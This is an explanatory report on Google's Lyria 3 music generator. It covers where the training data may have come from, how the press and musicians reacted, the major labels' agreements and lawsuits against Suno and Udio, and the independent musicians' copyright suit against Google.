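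It is more doubtful that stock music alone could produce Lyria 3. Lyria 3 sings in several languages and writes full songs, while the Magenta models make instrumental music with at most a few wordless vocal sounds. The musicians' lawyers attribute this difference to their clients' recordings. But the difference is partly Google's choice, since the model card for Magenta RealTime 2 lists the mostly instrumental data among its measures to limit harm. The open Magenta models also have to be small and fast enough to run live on a user's computer. Lyria 3 must have learned to sing from a large amount of vocal music, but that music could have come from licensed catalogues, commissioned sessions or unlicensed copies.

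### YouTube videos in Gemini and Veo

Google has acknowledged training other AI models on YouTube videos. CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025) reported that the company was drawing on a catalogue of 20 billion videos to train Gemini and the video generator Veo 3. Google said it used only a subset of the videos and respected its deals with particular creators and media groups. A YouTube spokesperson added that the company had long used the site's videos to improve its products, and that AI had not changed this.

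According to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*, YouTube had described this use of videos in a blog post the previous September, but few people noticed until CNBC's report. People who post videos cannot opt out unless they have an agreement with Google that excludes their work.

Veo 3 is the more relevant of the two models because it generates sound as well as pictures. Many YouTube videos contain music, so unless Google removed it, Veo probably learned from some recorded songs. CNBC did not mention Lyria, though, and a subset chosen for a video model might leave out official music releases. The promise to honour agreements makes that omission more plausible, because record companies have contracts with YouTube, while most independent musicians have only the terms of service. If some of those contracts forbid training, Google would have had to treat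 major-label recordings more carefully than independent ones. The subset could still be very large, since one per cent of 20 billion videos is 200 million, four times as many as the MuLan researchers started with.

### How far this history supports an inference about Lyria 3

At least some of Lyria 3's training music probably came from YouTube. Google's researchers probably used the site for MuLan, and the company has confirmed using it for other AI models. Google's training statement also cites its terms of service. The company would have little reason to cite them if it had trained only on stock music and negotiated catalogues, though its lawyers may have listed every available ground as a precaution.

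The evidence that Google trained Lyria on major-label recordings is strong for the first version and weaker for the third. Billboard had four sources in 2024, and YouTube did not dispute their account in its published reply. Over the next two years, Google had time to sign agreements, remove catalogues or do both, and it could have trained each new model on different data. It had an incentive to make such changes because it was moving from a small experiment to a product for hundreds of millions of people and for businesses that worry about copyright claims. But it also had reasons to keep the old recordings, because they were already on its computers and a model trained without the best-known popular music might have been worse at imitating popular styles.

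The size of MusicLM's collection, 280,000 hours, is weak evidence that Google copied the music without permission, because Google later obtained 190,000 hours of stock music for Magenta RealTime. The case that the older collections included commercial songs rests more on details such as the artist names, the cover versions and the music videos. None of those details shows whether Google had a contract for a particular recording. A research paper that doesn't mention licences does not prove that there were none, since papers on machine learning often leave them out.

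The inference is weaker still for an individual musician. Even if Google drew Lyria 3's data from the same pool as MuLan's, the 50 million videos in that pool equal only 0.25% of the 20 billion that CNBC reported were on YouTube in 2025. The chance that any one song was included would be higher than this because only some YouTube videos are music videos, and it would probably be higher again for a popular song that appears in many uploads. A singer with a dozen little-known tracks on YouTube cannot work out whether any of them was included without knowing how Google selected the videos.

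## How did the music press and musicians react to the launch?

The first reports mostly repeated Google's description of Lyria 3 and added a sentence or two of doubt. Critics raised three complaints: Google had not disclosed the training data, cheap generated music would compete with working musicians, and synthetic tracks were already flooding streaming services. Reporters quoted hardly any musicians by name, so the early reaction came mainly from journalists. The musicians who were publicly named in the following weeks had either sued Google or worked with it.

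### How reporters read "very mindful of copyright"

MusicRadar, a site for people who make music, said directly under its headline that "questions remain over" Lyria 3's training. In the article, Beth Simpson also raised questions about "the legality of all this" and reported that Google had given its three legal grounds to a Billboard journalist only when pushed.

Simpson also quoted a launch-day post on X. The commenter pointed out that Google had not said what it trained Lyria on, wrote that the "mindful" wording "sounds worryingly like intentional misdirection", and told readers to assume that Google had used copyrighted work without a licence unless it said otherwise. MusicRadar identified the person only as "one commenter on Twitter/X", so readers can judge the post only by its argument.

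The argument is somewhat persuasive. A company that had paid for all its training music would have good reason to say so, to please musicians and reassure business customers. But contracts with record companies are usually confidential, and a company that expects lawsuits may say little even when its position is sound. Google's silence is therefore some evidence of unlicensed copying, but not proof. The word "intentional" is harder to justify, although Google had a more precise statement ready for Billboard and left it out of the launch post.

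Music Business Worldwide listed the same three grounds, introducing them with "MBW understands that to mean". Reporters often use "understands" for information from a source they can't name, so Google may have explained the phrase privately to the trade press. The article also cited Billboard's 2024 report on Google's earlier training, which gave readers a reason to doubt Google's assurance.

The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3* said it was unclear what "mindful" meant in practice, because Google had disclosed neither its training data nor its commercial deals.

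Other outlets took the phrase as reassurance. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out music generation for all with Lyria 3* (2026) quoted it, then used "As such" to introduce Google's rule about prompts that name an artist. Google's post mentions the rule right after its care in training but doesn't say that one led to the other. A model trained on all of Whitney Houston's records could still be blocked from imitating her. No Film School's *Google Launches Lyria 3* repeated the phrase for filmmakers as part of Google's aim to develop AI responsibly. Digital Watch's headline, *Google’s Lyria 3 advances generative AI music with transparency and copyright safeguards*, credited Google with transparency, but this referred to a watermark, which doesn't show what the model was trained on.

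The Batch went furthest, stating that Google had licensed the training data, although the same article lists "training data and methods" among the things Google had not disclosed. It also called the licensing a significant change from Lyria 2, which had "reportedly" learned from copyrighted recordings without authorisation. If this refers to Billboard's report, The Batch named the wrong model, because Billboard published that story 15 months before Lyria 2 came out. Many readers of The Batch build software with AI, and those considering Lyria for a product could have concluded that the copyright question was settled.

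The independent musicians' lawsuit in March, led by the Chicago firefighter and songwriter David Woulard according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026), prompted a more critical reading of the launch post. Complete Music Update's *Google had every opportunity to train its AI legally* asked where independent artists would stand even if Google did have permission from the larger labels it deals with directly. Google's statements could be true, and it could have respected all its partner agreements, without ever asking permission from musicians who have no such agreement.

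Complete Music Update, a London trade publication, also distinguished between YouTube and Google DeepMind, which built Lyria. In its view, YouTube had talked about AI more cautiously than the start-ups Suno and Udio, and had promised in 2023 to embrace the technology "responsibly together with our music partners". It judged DeepMind "a little less cautious". Some people in the music business dealt mostly with YouTube, which may help to explain why they trusted Google more than its training record seemed to justify.

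### Competition with working musicians

Critics of AI music often object to unlicensed training and cheap competition together. If Google had paid to license every recording it used, the first objection would largely disappear, but a composer of advertising music would still face the same cheap competitor.

*Google’s new music tool, Lyria 3 is here* (2026), a column published in The Next Web the day after the launch, made the most sustained case about competition. The columnist did not expect Lyria to make professional musicians obsolete, but argued that casual listeners find its output adequate and that online platforms reward whatever is cheap, quick and easy to share. In the columnist's view, platforms that accept adequate music have less need for skilled songwriters, and a generation of users may come to think that making music means typing a description. The columnist called this "obsolescence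 by trivialisation" and a devaluation of craft.

The column argues partly that good songs come from pain, which software cannot feel. That may matter to someone choosing an album, but it probably matters much less to a company that needs 20 seconds of background guitar for a product video. Its economic argument is stronger, and people with no particular attachment to songwriting made similar points. EMARKETER's *Google’s Lyria 3 could disrupt stock music and licensing markets*, written for marketers, noted that brands had previously hired artists to compose music or licensed existing tracks, and suggested that they might now generate some of their music. The Batch expected people who make YouTube clips to increasingly use Lyria instead of pre-recorded music. YouTube already offered some of them Music Assistant, a tool that generates free instrumental backing tracks, according to Music Business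 Worldwide.

These forecasts concern musicians who write background music for hire or for stock libraries more than they concern singers with a following, because a video maker will often accept a substitute, while a fan who wants a new song by a particular artist won't. In February 2026 the product had just come out, so nobody could yet show lost commissions or falling licence fees.

The Batch stressed the size of Google's audience, comparing Gemini's more than 750 million users with Suno's about two million paying subscribers and Udio's 3.3 million monthly users. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most people use Gemini for something other than music, while Suno's subscribers presumably all want to make songs. Still, if only one in a hundred Gemini users tried Lyria in a month, that would be 7.5 million people, more than the Suno and Udio figures combined.

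Several reviewers thought the first version was too limited to worry about. Engadget's headline was "Gemini can now generate a 30-second approximation of what real music sounds like", though the article described results from short prompts as "serviceable". Gizmodo's *Google launches music generation model to make songs* called Google's remark that the goal was not a musical masterpiece "a nice way to say some of these songs are gonna be bad". The Decoder still considered Suno the only widely available high-quality generator. The Next Web's columnist agreed that nobody could do much with 30 seconds.

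This could reasonably reassure a songwriter in February, but it was less reassuring for a composer of commercials, because 30 seconds is a standard length for a television advertisement and "serviceable" music may be all the client needs. Google raised the 30-second limit to three minutes five weeks later, so reviewers who relied on the length of the tracks were judging a temporary restriction.

The Next Web's columnist even welcomed the limit as a way to avoid disputes about training data. The limit could reduce the risk that a track reproduces a long stretch of an existing song, but it doesn't affect the copies made for training.

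Amante, who makes music, tested the tool for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore in *How does Google's Lyria 3 music generator work?* and asked whether it was a competitor or an ally. Amante liked the idea of speeding up some stages of the work, but still wanted to argue ideas out with a producer or build them by hand in recording software. The columnist suggested a similar loss by quoting Tom Waits, who learned by listening to records and asking other musicians how they had done something. Both writers value the process of making music, whatever the quality of the result. Hobbyists can keep working the old way, but professionals may not be able to if clients start to expect the price and speed of a generator.

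### The flood of synthetic tracks

The complaint about volume concerns what happens after people make the songs. Ross (2026), in *Google gives Gemini the ability to make AI-generated music*, a report for the dance-music magazine Mixmag, gave the training data half a sentence and spent more space on the streaming services. Deezer was then receiving 60,000 AI-made tracks a day. Ross reported that it had demonetised 85 per cent of all such tracks, meaning that it no longer paid royalties on them, and had begun selling its detection software to other companies. Apple Music had demonetised two billion "fraudulent" streams in the previous year, worth about $17 million in royalties:

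$17,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = $0.0085, or a little under one cent per stream

Fraud at that rate is profitable only in bulk, and a music generator can produce the many tracks it requires. Someone can upload thousands of tracks and have software play each one a modest number of times, which attracts less attention than millions of plays of one song. Streaming services commonly divide a shared pool of money according to the number of plays, so fake plays reduce what everyone else earns. But Apple's figure, as Ross reported it, covers fraudulent streams in general, so some of that money may have gone to fake plays of songs that people made.

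Google was responsible for little of this in February. Ross named Suno and Udio as examples of generators whose tracks Deezer could detect, and the figure of 60,000 daily uploads predates Lyria 3. Deezer's count had risen to about 90,000 a day by September, but it doesn't show how many of the extra tracks were made with Lyria 3. The worry in February was that Google would make the problem worse by offering a free generator to far more people.

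Google put a SynthID watermark in every Lyria 3 track, and some of its competitors had no equivalent. MusicRadar thought the watermark should make it "fairly easy" for Spotify and other platforms to flag Lyria's output, but that depends on the platforms having a detector and choosing to use it. At launch, the public could check a track by uploading it to Gemini and asking whether Google's AI made it. This suits an individual listener better than a service that receives tens of thousands of tracks a day.

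The tone became harsher when Google bought ProducerAI six days after the launch. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Slop Machine Is Coming for Your Music* described the purchase as part of a bid "to blanket the Earth with AI". "Slop" is a common insult for mass-produced, low-quality AI material. The purchase also made Google's modest framing less convincing, because ProducerAI was a tool for building whole songs.

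The Next Web's columnist blamed listeners, rather than the big technology companies, for confusing novelty with art. As a remedy, the column recommended that listeners use services such as Deezer, which label AI tracks and exclude them from recommendations and royalties. These measures protect the income of people who release music, but they do not pay musicians for recordings that developers have already used in training.

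### The case for "fun", and the artists who worked with Google

Google presented Lyria 3 as a way to have fun, and many of its likely uses fit that description, such as the custom birthday cards and "a ballad from your pet's POV" that Music Business Worldwide mentioned. Hardly anyone would have hired a songwriter for these, so generating them takes almost no work away from songwriters. Even The Next Web's columnist thought turning a photo or a mood into a short track sounded like fun.

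The Decoder doubted that the description of the tool as fun would hold. It cited AI songs on the streaming charts and the record companies' lawsuits as signs that AI music was already more than a novelty. In March, Google offered the longer version to businesses, so harmless uses such as birthday songs were only part of the market it was pursuing.

Google also cited its work with musicians. Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote in the launch post that the company had developed the technology "in collaboration with the music community" since 2023. In its March announcement, Google added that musicians, producers and songwriters who tried its experimental Music AI Sandbox had helped shape Lyria 3. It said that Yung Spielburg, a Grammy-winning producer, had used Lyria while composing and producing the score of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short film by Google DeepMind, and that the DJ and producer François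 K had worked with it in repeated rounds on a forthcoming song.

Both collaborations suggest that experienced professionals could use the software in their own work. This is close to what The Next Web's columnist wanted from AI, an assistant to the composer rather than a replacement. But Google's account includes no comment from either artist, and one of the two projects was Google's own film. Google did not say whether it had paid the artists, nor did it say that either had licensed recordings for training. The partnerships support Google's claim to have consulted musicians, but they have little bearing on whether it had permission to use their music, because a producer can enjoy using Lyria without knowing whose songs it was trained on.

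Newton-Rex had raised a similar objection in 2024, when he wrote about the first Lyria. He argued that the well-known singers at its launch had made Google look like the company doing AI music ethically, until Billboard reported how it had trained the model. He also thought that showing off a product before negotiations were over put pressure on rights holders, because any who refused would be denying the public something Google had already promised. In 2024, Google had offered only demonstrations and a small YouTube experiment. By the end of February 2026, people around the world were making songs with Lyria 3, so a record company that objected would have faced more pressure.

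## How did record companies respond, and what do their agreements with Google cover?

The three largest record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, do not seem to have commented publicly on Lyria 3. By the time it came out, all three had sued Suno and Udio over their training, and Universal and Warner had begun settling those cases in return for licences. All three also license their music to YouTube. Universal says its latest YouTube contract contains protections on AI, but it has not said whether these cover training. No published agreement shows that a record company let Google train Lyria on its catalogue, or that one refused.

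### The majors' silence on Lyria 3

A few web searches found no statement about Lyria 3 from any of the major record companies, and a single combined search for trade bodies also found none. No search dealt separately with the large music publishers, and the searches could easily have missed a brief remark to a reporter. Music Business Worldwide's launch report quoted no record company on Lyria 3, though it quoted what Universal had said the previous October about its YouTube deal.

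Universal's executives had an opportunity to comment on Lyria 3 when they spoke to investors on 5 March, 15 days after the launch. Chief executive Sir Lucian Grainge discussed AI partners including Udio, Stability AI, the start-up Klay and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more*. Google is not among the AI partners in that report. Someone also asked whether established streaming services already had the rights they would need to launch AI products. Google's phrase "partner agreements" raises a similar question. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, called the products in development "incredibly compelling" but, as reported, did not say who held the rights.

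Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, was YouTube's chief business officer from 2010 to 2022, so he probably knows more about Google's music contracts than almost anyone else in the record business. At an investor conference about two weeks after the launch, he praised Suno as a new source of income. He said that Warner's AI partners pay a share of the revenue from what users create, whereas news publishers accept flat fees. Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more* does not mention Lyria. In August, he told investors that deals with Suno, Stability AI, Klay and Udio would add to Warner's subscription income, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue*.

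Google's absence from the August list is stronger evidence that Warner has no AI deal with Google than the silence about Lyria is, because a company that wants investors to value its AI income has good reason to mention such a large customer. The evidence is still weak, since Kyncl was naming the partners that would raise subscription income, and a payment for training could be part of Warner's general contract with YouTube.

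### How Suno and Udio became licensees

The major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 through the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), their US trade body. They sought up to $150,000 for each work infringed, according to the ABA Journal, an American lawyers' magazine. RIAA chief executive Mitch Glazier said the music business was already working with "responsible developers", and contrasted them with "unlicensed services like Suno and Udio".

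Google's place in that division is unclear. Five months earlier, Billboard had reported that Google trained the first Lyria on major-label recordings before asking the labels for permission. If so, Google had acted much like the two start-ups, although it already had contracts with the labels for YouTube and was asking for further rights.

Universal was the first to settle, reaching a deal with Udio on 29 October 2025. Udio agreed to launch a subscription service with AI trained on licensed music from Universal's artists, who would receive money from both the settlement and the new licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reported that Warner settled with Udio on 19 November in a deal covering both compositions and recordings. On 25 November, Warner also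 signed a licensing deal with Suno, ending its part of a lawsuit that TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* put at $500 million.

Warner obtained money and changes to Suno's product. Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on fully licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). It also promised to limit how many songs users can download. Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal* reported that Warner was said to have received a stake in Suno. The record company BMG licensed Suno in August 2026.

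Sony has signed AI licences as well. In November 2025 Klay became the first AI music service with deals from all three majors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno will be reading Robert Kyncl's new blog post very closely*. All three majors are therefore willing to license training on some terms. It is less clear how much of the money reaches performers. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

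### The cases that continue

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. Their original complaint listed 560 works. During the case they had Audible Magic, which identifies recordings by their audio fingerprints, search Suno's training data for their music. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that in May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 recordings, which they called "only a small fraction" of the matches. Suno had already acknowledged training on "tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings", presumably including some owned by the major record companies.

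The judge said that the extra works belonged in a parallel case, so on 18 September Universal and Sony filed a second lawsuit over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the legal maximum for wilful infringement, the damages would be:

60,202 × $150,000 = about $9.03 billion

The new suit also targets v6, the models Suno had launched nine days earlier. Suno released v6 in partnership with Warner, BMG and Believe and said it would retire its older models (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Universal and Sony argue that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Suno answers that it used licensed content, its users' creations and its own work (Begeek, *Suno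 pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent*, 2026). The dispute is presumably about the users' creations, which people made with earlier models that Suno had trained on the majors' recordings.

If a court accepts this argument, a developer that trained an early model without permission could not fix the problem by later buying licences and training its next model partly on songs the early one generated. That could matter for Lyria, but Google has not said whether it trained Lyria 3 on any AI-made music.

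Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. In June 2026 a New York judge refused to let it add 30,442 recordings to a case about 333, because adding so many near the end of document discovery would change the scope of the case. Sony sued again the next month (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). The new claim covers about 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*.

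On 1 December, the court hearing the original case ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December. The two sides have hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). These lawsuits have let the majors search Suno's training data, and will soon let Sony see what Udio's users asked for and received. The majors have no similar access to Google's data because they have not sued over Lyria.

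### What is public about the agreements with Google

Google has not said which contracts it means by "partner agreements". The most relevant public one is Universal's renewal with YouTube, which Grainge announced on 30 October 2025, the day after the Udio settlement. It covers both recordings and compositions, and all of YouTube's music services. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has struck a new YouTube deal that includes ‘guardrails’ around AI*, Grainge said it included "really important guardrails and protection" for artists and writers "around gen AI content", and Nash spoke of "key protections". Neither is reported to have mentioned training.

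"Gen AI content" most naturally means material that AI has produced, such as fake songs in a famous singer's voice. Universal's other contracts support this reading. Nash told investors in March that its agreements with streaming platforms include "anti-AI dilution" terms, which require a service to exclude purely AI-made tracks when it calculates each rights holder's share of streams. Universal's later agreement with TikTok also has AI protections. That Eric Alper's *Universal Music Group and TikTok Sign New Multi-Year Global Licensing Agreement* describes one, a commitment to remove unauthorised AI-generated music. Google could meet obligations like these and still train a model on Universal's catalogue.

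The YouTube contract may also restrict training, since the two executives only briefly described a long, confidential document. Two weeks earlier, Grainge had told staff that Universal would not license models that use an artist's voice without consent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*. Lyria 3 doesn't imitate named singers, but it would break that rule if "use" includes training and Google trained it on their records without consent.

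Google released Lyria 3 less than four months after the contract was renewed, and may have collected much of the training data well before then. Any copies of Universal's music made before the renewal would need to be covered by an older agreement, a clause that applied to past copying, or one of Google's other two legal grounds.

The latest YouTube renewals that web searches found for Sony and Warner date from 2017. According to Fortune's *YouTube Just Took a Huge Step Towards Taking On Spotify* (2017), the deals with Universal and Sony included a promise of stricter policing of user uploads and prepared the way for a paid music service. Tubefilter's coverage of Warner's renewal is also about user uploads and pay. All three companies signed six years before the first Lyria. Sony and Warner have very probably renewed since, and the newer contracts may address AI, but the searches found no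 public account of their terms.

Google could argue that an old, broadly worded licence already covers training. YouTube's conduct suggests that it was not confident of this, since companies rarely pay for rights they are sure they have. It obtained separate licences from Universal and Warner in 2023 for the AI voices in Dream Track. In *YouTube is trying to make AI music deals with major record labels*, Weatherbed reported that in June 2024 YouTube was seeking AI deals with the major labels and expected to launch new tools trained with the help of those deals. But YouTube may have wanted something more, such as the use of famous voices, or just good relations with the labels.

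Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* assumes that the contracts negotiated by labels and distributors do not grant training rights as broad as those Google claims under YouTube's standard terms. This is reasonable because these companies employ lawyers to negotiate, but the article does not quote any contract. It also points out that many independent musicians have a distributor that supplies their songs to YouTube's music app under its own contract, while they upload their videos themselves under the standard terms. They might therefore be affected by a "partner agreement" that someone else negotiated and they have never seen.

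Believe's partnership with Flow Music offers artists a tool and asks for their feedback. It gives Google no evident right to train on their recordings, and Google does not claim ownership of what they make with the tool, according to Forsgren. Google announced the partnership in May 2026, after releasing Lyria 3 Pro, so the deal is unlikely to be the source of its right to train that model. Believe may have a separate, older contract that supplies its artists' music to YouTube, but the announcement gives no terms for one.

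| Agreement | Public terms on AI | Permits training? | Forbids training? | Limits outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and YouTube, 2025 | "Guardrails" and "key protections" | Not known | Not known | Probably, judging by the wording |
| Sony and YouTube, 2017 | None found | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Warner and YouTube, 2017 | None found | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Dream Track licences, 2023 | AI versions of consenting artists' voices | Not known | Not known | Yes, to the artists who took part |
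| Believe and Flow Music, 2026 | Use of the tool, with feedback from artists | No permission announced | No ban announced | None announced |

### Why have the majors sued the start-ups and not Google?

None of the majors has explained this publicly, so any answer is an inference from their contracts, their income and their behaviour elsewhere.

Their existing contracts are probably part of the reason, even if those contracts do not permit training. When the majors sued Suno and Udio, they could say that neither company had any licence. Google has licences from all three and could argue over their wording in its defence, as it has done with the independent musicians. Labels can also put pressure on Google when their contracts come up for renewal. Universal obtained its AI protections in a renewal negotiation, without a lawsuit.

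Money is another likely reason. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, a figure that Google included in its court filing against the independent musicians, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. Suno's subscribers were paying about $300 million a year in early 2026, by Kyncl's account:

$8 billion ÷ $300 million = about 27

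YouTube therefore paid the music industry about 27 times what Suno's subscribers paid Suno. The $8 billion went to the whole industry, so the majors received only part of it, but *Universal Music Group shares rise after Q3 beat, new deals announced*, a report on Investing.com, describes YouTube as Universal's second-largest client. A lawsuit that damaged this relationship could cost Universal far more than it could hope to earn from an AI music service.

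YouTube depends on the majors too. Kyncl recalled that music accounted for a "massive portion" of its views during his time there. The labels have also criticised YouTube while earning money from it. In 2017 the RIAA accused it of exploiting the law that protects websites from liability for their users' uploads, and Warner's top executive attacked YouTube again while renewing Warner's contract with it, according to Tubefilter. Fear of losing income may explain why the majors have not sued Google, but it does not fully explain why they seem to have said nothing about Lyria 3.

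Private negotiation would explain the silence better. YouTube was seeking AI deals in 2024, and Google wrote in March 2026 that it had developed its music tools "in close partnership with the industry". Kyncl has said he spent his early years at YouTube replacing copyright lawsuits with commercial relationships, and he sees the dispute with Suno in similar terms. People who expect to reach a deal have good reason not to attack each other in public. Eight days after the launch, the research firm Enders Analysis still called YouTube "a sleeping giant" in AI music in *Major music AI deals* (2026), which suggests that the firm expected more from YouTube.

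There is much less evidence that these talks produced a licence to train Lyria. Record companies like to publicise such deals. In September, Universal Music Group (2026) announced a multi-year licence with the audio company ElevenLabs for a platform where fans can remix songs by participating artists. A similar agreement with Google would be bigger news, and Google could use it to answer its critics. The two sides might still keep it secret if it were one clause in a larger YouTube contract, or if Google did not want other rights holders to learn the price.

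The majors may also be waiting for a fair use ruling in the Suno case, where the motions that could settle the question are due on 9 April 2027. If Suno loses, the majors could cite a strong precedent when demanding payment from Google, without having sued one of their largest customers. Complete Music Update noted that Google might benefit as well, since its relationships with the music industry could help it obtain licences more easily than most start-ups. If Suno wins, Google will have a stronger argument that it can train on the majors' recordings in the United States without paying, unless its contracts with them forbid it.

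## What do the independent musicians suing Google allege?

Ten musicians and one band's company allege that Google copied their songs to train Lyria 3 and now uses it to compete with them. They have documents on how Google trained older models, but none showing that their songs were in Lyria's training data. In June, Google asked the court to dismiss all sixteen claims. Its arguments are strongest on the claims that depend on Lyria's output, because the musicians have not identified any Lyria track that copies their work. Google relied mainly on the licence in YouTube's terms of service to answer the allegation that it copied their songs.

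### Who is suing, and what do they want?

Loevy & Loevy filed the 118-page complaint in the federal court in Chicago on 6 March 2026, 16 days after the launch. The case, *Kogon v. Google*, went to Judge Sunil R. Harjani, who set the first hearing for 26 May, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Sunil R. Harjani assigned Kogon v. Google* (2026).

Sam Kogon is a New York singer-songwriter. David Woulard, the firefighter, records as Davo Sounds and sings in the R&B band Attack the Sound, whose company is also a plaintiff. Stan and James Burjek, a father and son, make folk rock in a home studio in Shorewood, Illinois. Berk Ergoz, Hamza Jilani, Maatkara Wilson and Arjun Singh play in the Chicago band Directrix, and Michael Mell is a songwriter and producer in Atlanta. Magnus Fiennes, probably the best-established plaintiff, is a Los Angeles composer who scored the BBC series *Death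 in Paradise* and has written music for Coca-Cola and Ford campaigns. All except Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio in October 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*.

Fiennes and Kogon earn part of their living by selling synchronisation licences, which let buyers use a song in a film, programme or advertisement. Buyers choose music by mood, genre and length, much as Lyria users do in their prompts, so these two have the most to lose from a cheap generator. The Burjeks and the members of Directrix are not full-time musicians.

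The plaintiffs want to represent independent artists across the United States, whom they define to include songwriters, producers, heirs and independent labels. They propose fifteen overlapping classes and subclasses, such as owners of registered recordings, owners of unregistered lyrics, and Illinois residents whose voices Google allegedly analysed. They exclude anyone who signed a written licence expressly allowing Google to train on the work. The judge would have to approve these classes before the eleven plaintiffs could sue on anyone else's behalf.

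The plaintiffs haven't named a total sum. They seek up to $150,000 for wilful infringement of each work registered in time. They also seek $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation involving copyright management information, the data that identifies a work and its owner, and $1,000 or $5,000 for each violation involving a voiceprint. Their most disruptive request may be for a court order requiring Google to destroy its copies of their songs and, if necessary, to delete or alter the parts of its models that derive from them. A model doesn't store what it learned from each song in a separate place, so such an order could force Google to train a new model.

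### The alleged pipeline, step by step

Loevy & Loevy describe a process that begins with copying a song and ends with Google keeping the copy for its next model. They plead much of it "on information and belief". The table shows which stages they support with documents.

| Alleged stage | Evidence offered | Does the evidence concern Lyria 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Google extracts the audio from its source | Research datasets made from YouTube clips | No |
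| It converts the audio to a standard format | None | No |
| It cuts the audio into clips | Papers on MuLan and MusicLM | No |
| It turns the clips into numerical codes, or tokens | Papers on earlier audio models | No |
| Names, titles and ownership data are lost | None that describes the loss | No |
| Google stores the results and reuses them for later versions | Lyria 3's model card | Only for work on that model |

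The evidence for extraction includes AudioSet, a Google collection of ten-second clips from more than two million YouTube videos, over a million of them labelled as music. Google's researchers later had musicians write captions for 5,521 of these clips, and told anyone who wanted to use the captions to download the videos and cut out the right seconds. Google therefore had long experience of turning YouTube videos into training material. But AudioSet is small by the standards of music generators:

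2,000,000 clips × 10 seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 5,600 hours

That is 2 per cent of the 280,000 hours used for MusicLM, so it shows that Google had the method but not that Google used it for Lyria.

The clipping is better documented. MusicLM's training program repeatedly took random 30-second excerpts to learn a song's broad structure and 10-second excerpts to learn its detailed sound. The tokenising method came from SoundStream, a 2021 Google system that turns sound into codes from a fixed set. A second system, AudioLM, learned to predict the next code in a series. Loevy & Loevy call this a "consistent technical architecture" running through Google's published work and treat Lyria as its commercial product.

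Lyria 3 does not seem to fit that description. According to its model card, it uses latent diffusion rather than predicting codes one after another. The lawyers seem to have inferred its design from older systems, so little of the alleged pipeline is based on evidence about Lyria 3 itself. This probably doesn't hurt the copying claims, since training a diffusion model also requires copying and encoding the recordings.

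The lawyers' own evidence also complicates their allegation that Google discarded artists' names, titles and the ISRC, a code that identifies a particular recording. They point out that Google trained MuLan with text that included artists' names and song titles. Google may have removed this information from the audio files but kept it elsewhere, which would make it harder to argue that Google wanted to hide whose music it had.

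The most important allegation for Lyria 3 is that Google kept the copies it made for the first Lyria and reused them for Lyria 2 and Lyria 3. The lawyers state this as fact but cite no document. The model card describes removing duplicates, filtering and fine-tuning, so Google presumably handled the Lyria 3 audio many times, but the card doesn't trace any of it to an earlier version. If the lawyers are right, Billboard's report that Google trained the first Lyria on major-label recordings would also apply to Lyria 3, but it might not if Google assembled a new collection.

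The musicians also allege that Google distributed the songs to outside contractors. Their lawyers base this on the model card, which mentions tests by "specialist teams outside the model development group". Those teams could be Google employees, and people can test a music generator by listening to its output, without receiving the songs it was trained on.

### Google as host, rights manager and competitor

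Google already had a vast amount of music on YouTube, whereas Suno and Udio had to get their training music elsewhere. The plaintiffs argue that this makes Google's conduct worse.

Their argument starts with Content ID, which requires rights holders to supply a full-length recording and at least its title, artist and record label. Loevy & Loevy say there are more than 50 million of these reference files. They argue that artists and labels entrusted Google with the files to stop unauthorised copying, and that Google then used "the same infrastructure" to train a product that replaces their music. They plead this last claim on information and belief. In describing the eleven plaintiffs, they do not say that any supplied a reference file.

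Content ID is better evidence that Google could identify the owners of songs than that it copied them. A start-up that gathers audio from the internet might say it couldn't tell who owned each song, but Google would find that harder to argue because it uses Content ID to identify owners and pay them. If the plaintiffs prove that Google copied their songs without the right to, this knowledge could help them show that it acted wilfully, which raises the maximum damages.

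The plaintiffs also cite Content ID to argue for a class action. Courts are reluctant to certify a class whose members can't be identified. The plaintiffs' lawyers say Google could identify them by comparing its training records with its Content ID files and with public copyright registrations. They add that Google should not be able to defeat the class by refusing to disclose what it trained on.

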